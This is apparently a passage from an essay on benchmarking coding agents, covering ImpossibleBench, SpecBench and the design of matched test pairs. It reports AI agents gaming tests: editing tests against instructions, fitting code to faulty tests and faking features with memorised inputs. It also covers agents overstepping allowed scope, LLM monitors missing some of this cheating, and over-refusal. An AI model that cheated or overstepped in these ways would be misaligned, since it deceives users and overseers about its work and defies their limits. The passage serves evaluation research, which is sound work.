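The strict prompt describes the situation being tested, as "abstain or fix" does in FixedBench. With GPT-5, it almost eliminated cheating on short problems but reduced it only modestly in large projects. A tester who tried it only on short problems would have wrongly concluded that it was enough to prevent cheating.

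Another experiment suggests that GPT-5 did notice many of the contradictions among a large project's files. Zhong and colleagues told the agents to submit a short message asking for human help if they found an error in the task, and ended the run as soon as an agent did so. GPT-5's cheating rate on the SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. GPT-5 must have recognised the contradictions in order to report them.

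In the main experiment, the strict prompt told the agent to stop, but the agent had no way to do so because the harness kept returning failed submissions and prompting for more. The option to ask for help removed that conflict, much as "abstain or fix" made abstention an acceptable result. The effect varied by model, and Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

The original tasks complete a two-sided test, because each differs from its altered version only in the tests. Like the two-sided score, the difference between the two pass rates is zero both for an agent that forces every test to pass and for one that never submits anything. When Zhong and colleagues allowed repeated submissions, the average pass rate of all models rose from 80% to 83% on the original SWE-bench tasks and from 33% to 38% on the altered ones. The difference shrank from 47 points to 45, although the pass rate on the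 original tasks alone would have suggested an improvement.

A low cheating rate doesn't prove honesty, since an agent may try to cheat and fail. The more capable models in the test generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. A tester should therefore count runs where the agent reports the contradiction separately from runs where it submits code that doesn't work.

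Dishonest solutions are hard to find without the altered tests. Zhong and colleagues asked two Claude models to identify cheating from the records of the runs. The models caught 86 to 89% of the cheating runs on the short problems and 42 to 65% on SWE-bench. In one run they missed, the agent had justified following a faulty test by citing compatibility with older versions.

Hiding the tests from the agents reduced cheating to almost zero, but it also lowered the pass rate on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved the pass rate and stopped the agents from editing them, though not from writing code tailored to them. Both precautions are useful to a developer, but a tester who adopts them removes the temptation that the benchmark is meant to measure.

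### Longer projects and limits on what an agent may touch

*ImpossibleBench* tested models from 2025, and its rates may not hold for current ones. A later benchmark, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), tests for the same behaviour in much larger programs, without planting contradictions. Agents had to build 30 systems, from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent can see tests that check one feature at a time. Hidden tests check whether the features work together, as the specification requires. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test would do both in one query.

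The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests

Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's gap was between 43 and 48 points, depending on how the surrounding program chose which draft to develop further. The gap also grew with the size of the system, with the 90th-percentile gap rising by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some small systems produced large gaps and some large ones didn't.

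Zhao and colleagues interpret the gap as a measure of how far agents game the tests. In one run the agent plainly did game them, submitting a 2,900-line "compiler" that relied on memorised test inputs. An agent that left out the difficult features and said so would have scored lower on the visible tests than one that faked them. But an agent that builds each feature in good faith and fails to connect them would also show a gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if ordinary failure caused much of the gap. *ImpossibleBench* covers smaller tasks, but a pass there is much harder to explain without gaming.

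Another kind of task tests whether an agent stays within its authorised scope, meaning the files, systems and actions the user has permitted. *ImpossibleBench* includes a simple case in which the agent can edit the tests but is told not to. Many agents edited them anyway when that was the easiest way to pass.

A limit on what an agent may change can also conflict with an ordinary request. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a website's failing build but allows it to change only the website's own folder. The build fails because of a wrong setting in a file that several teams share. The agent should report the setting and stop, but a benchmark that scores only whether the build works would give it zero. The same benchmark would give full marks to an agent that changed the shared file, even though the change might break another team's program. The tester should record completed tasks and forbidden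 actions separately, because enough successful builds could outweigh a forbidden change in a combined score.

### Designing the cases

Testers of chatbots faced a similar problem before coding agents became common. A chatbot that refuses everything passes any test made up only of harmful requests. Tests of over-refusal therefore pair a harmful request with a harmless one that resembles it, such as how to kill a person and how to kill a process (a running program). A chatbot that reacts only to the word "kill" will refuse both or answer both, and so get one wrong.

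A benchmark of restraint can use the same design. Each pair should contain two versions of a task that differ in one fact, and that fact should decide whether the agent ought to do less or more:

| Request | Version that calls for less | Version that calls for more |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the amounts in a file | The user's own program writes the file and never leaves an amount blank | Customers upload the file |
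| Fix a reported bug | An earlier change fixed it completely | The earlier change missed one case |
| Get the build to work | The cause is in a file the agent may not change | The cause is in a file it may change |
| Make the function pass its tests | One test contradicts the specification | All the tests agree with it |

FixedBench's fixed and partly fixed tasks aren't matched pairs, because the partly fixed ones are harder. A tester could create matched pairs from bugs whose human-written fix has two parts. One version of the code would contain both parts and the other only one. The bug report would have to make clear that the missing part is required. Otherwise, an agent could reasonably stop after checking the report's example.

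Matched pairs also allow a stricter measure, the share of pairs in which the agent gets both versions right. An agent that always abstains or always edits scores zero on it. One that abstains at random with probability a gets both right with probability

a × (1 − a)

which is never more than 25%. If FixedBench's tasks had been matched pairs, GPT-5.4 mini could have got both versions right in at most 6.4% of them with the "abstain or fix" prompt, because it edited only that share of the partly fixed code.

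The cases should include situations that the prompt doesn't mention. A tester of "abstain or fix" could add other reasons to leave code alone, such as the reported behaviour being intended or the requested feature already existing under another name. Each needs a counterpart that requires a change, such as an existing feature that does almost what the user asked for but rounds the result. If a ruleset includes examples, the most revealing cases are those where an example suggests the wrong answer, as Ponytail's date field does for the booking form with taken nights.

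The downside of restraint should also be realistic in size and frequency. Every task in *ImpossibleBench* is impossible, which makes sense for measuring the tendency to cheat but not for predicting how often it will matter. If one ordinary task in a hundred had contradictory tests, a cheating rate of 54% would affect about 5 tasks in 1,000. Tuning a ruleset only on traps may also produce an agent that treats every request as a possible trap and keeps stopping to ask.

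FixedBench's figures show how much the mix matters. Suppose a team's list contains only fixed and partly fixed bugs, and let u be the share that needs no change. Let w be the harm done by a missed repair, measured in needless edits. For Sonnet 4.6, the "abstain or fix" prompt avoids 15.5 needless edits per 100 fixed bugs and adds 10.6 missed repairs per 100 partly fixed ones. It does more good than harm if

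15.5 × u > 10.6 × w × (1 − u)

If an unnecessary change and a missed repair are equally bad, the prompt is worth using when more than about 41% of the list needs no change. If a missed repair is five times as bad, that threshold rises to about 77%. The prompt would do better than this calculation suggests on a list that also contains many untouched bugs, because it didn't reduce repairs of those.

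The calculation uses both error rates, so the tester should publish them for each arm, along with the number of tasks each rate is based on. The tester should also count an honest report of an obstacle as a separate outcome. For the file of amounts, the two rates are how often the agent added a check that the user's own file didn't need and how often it left out a check that the customers' uploads needed.
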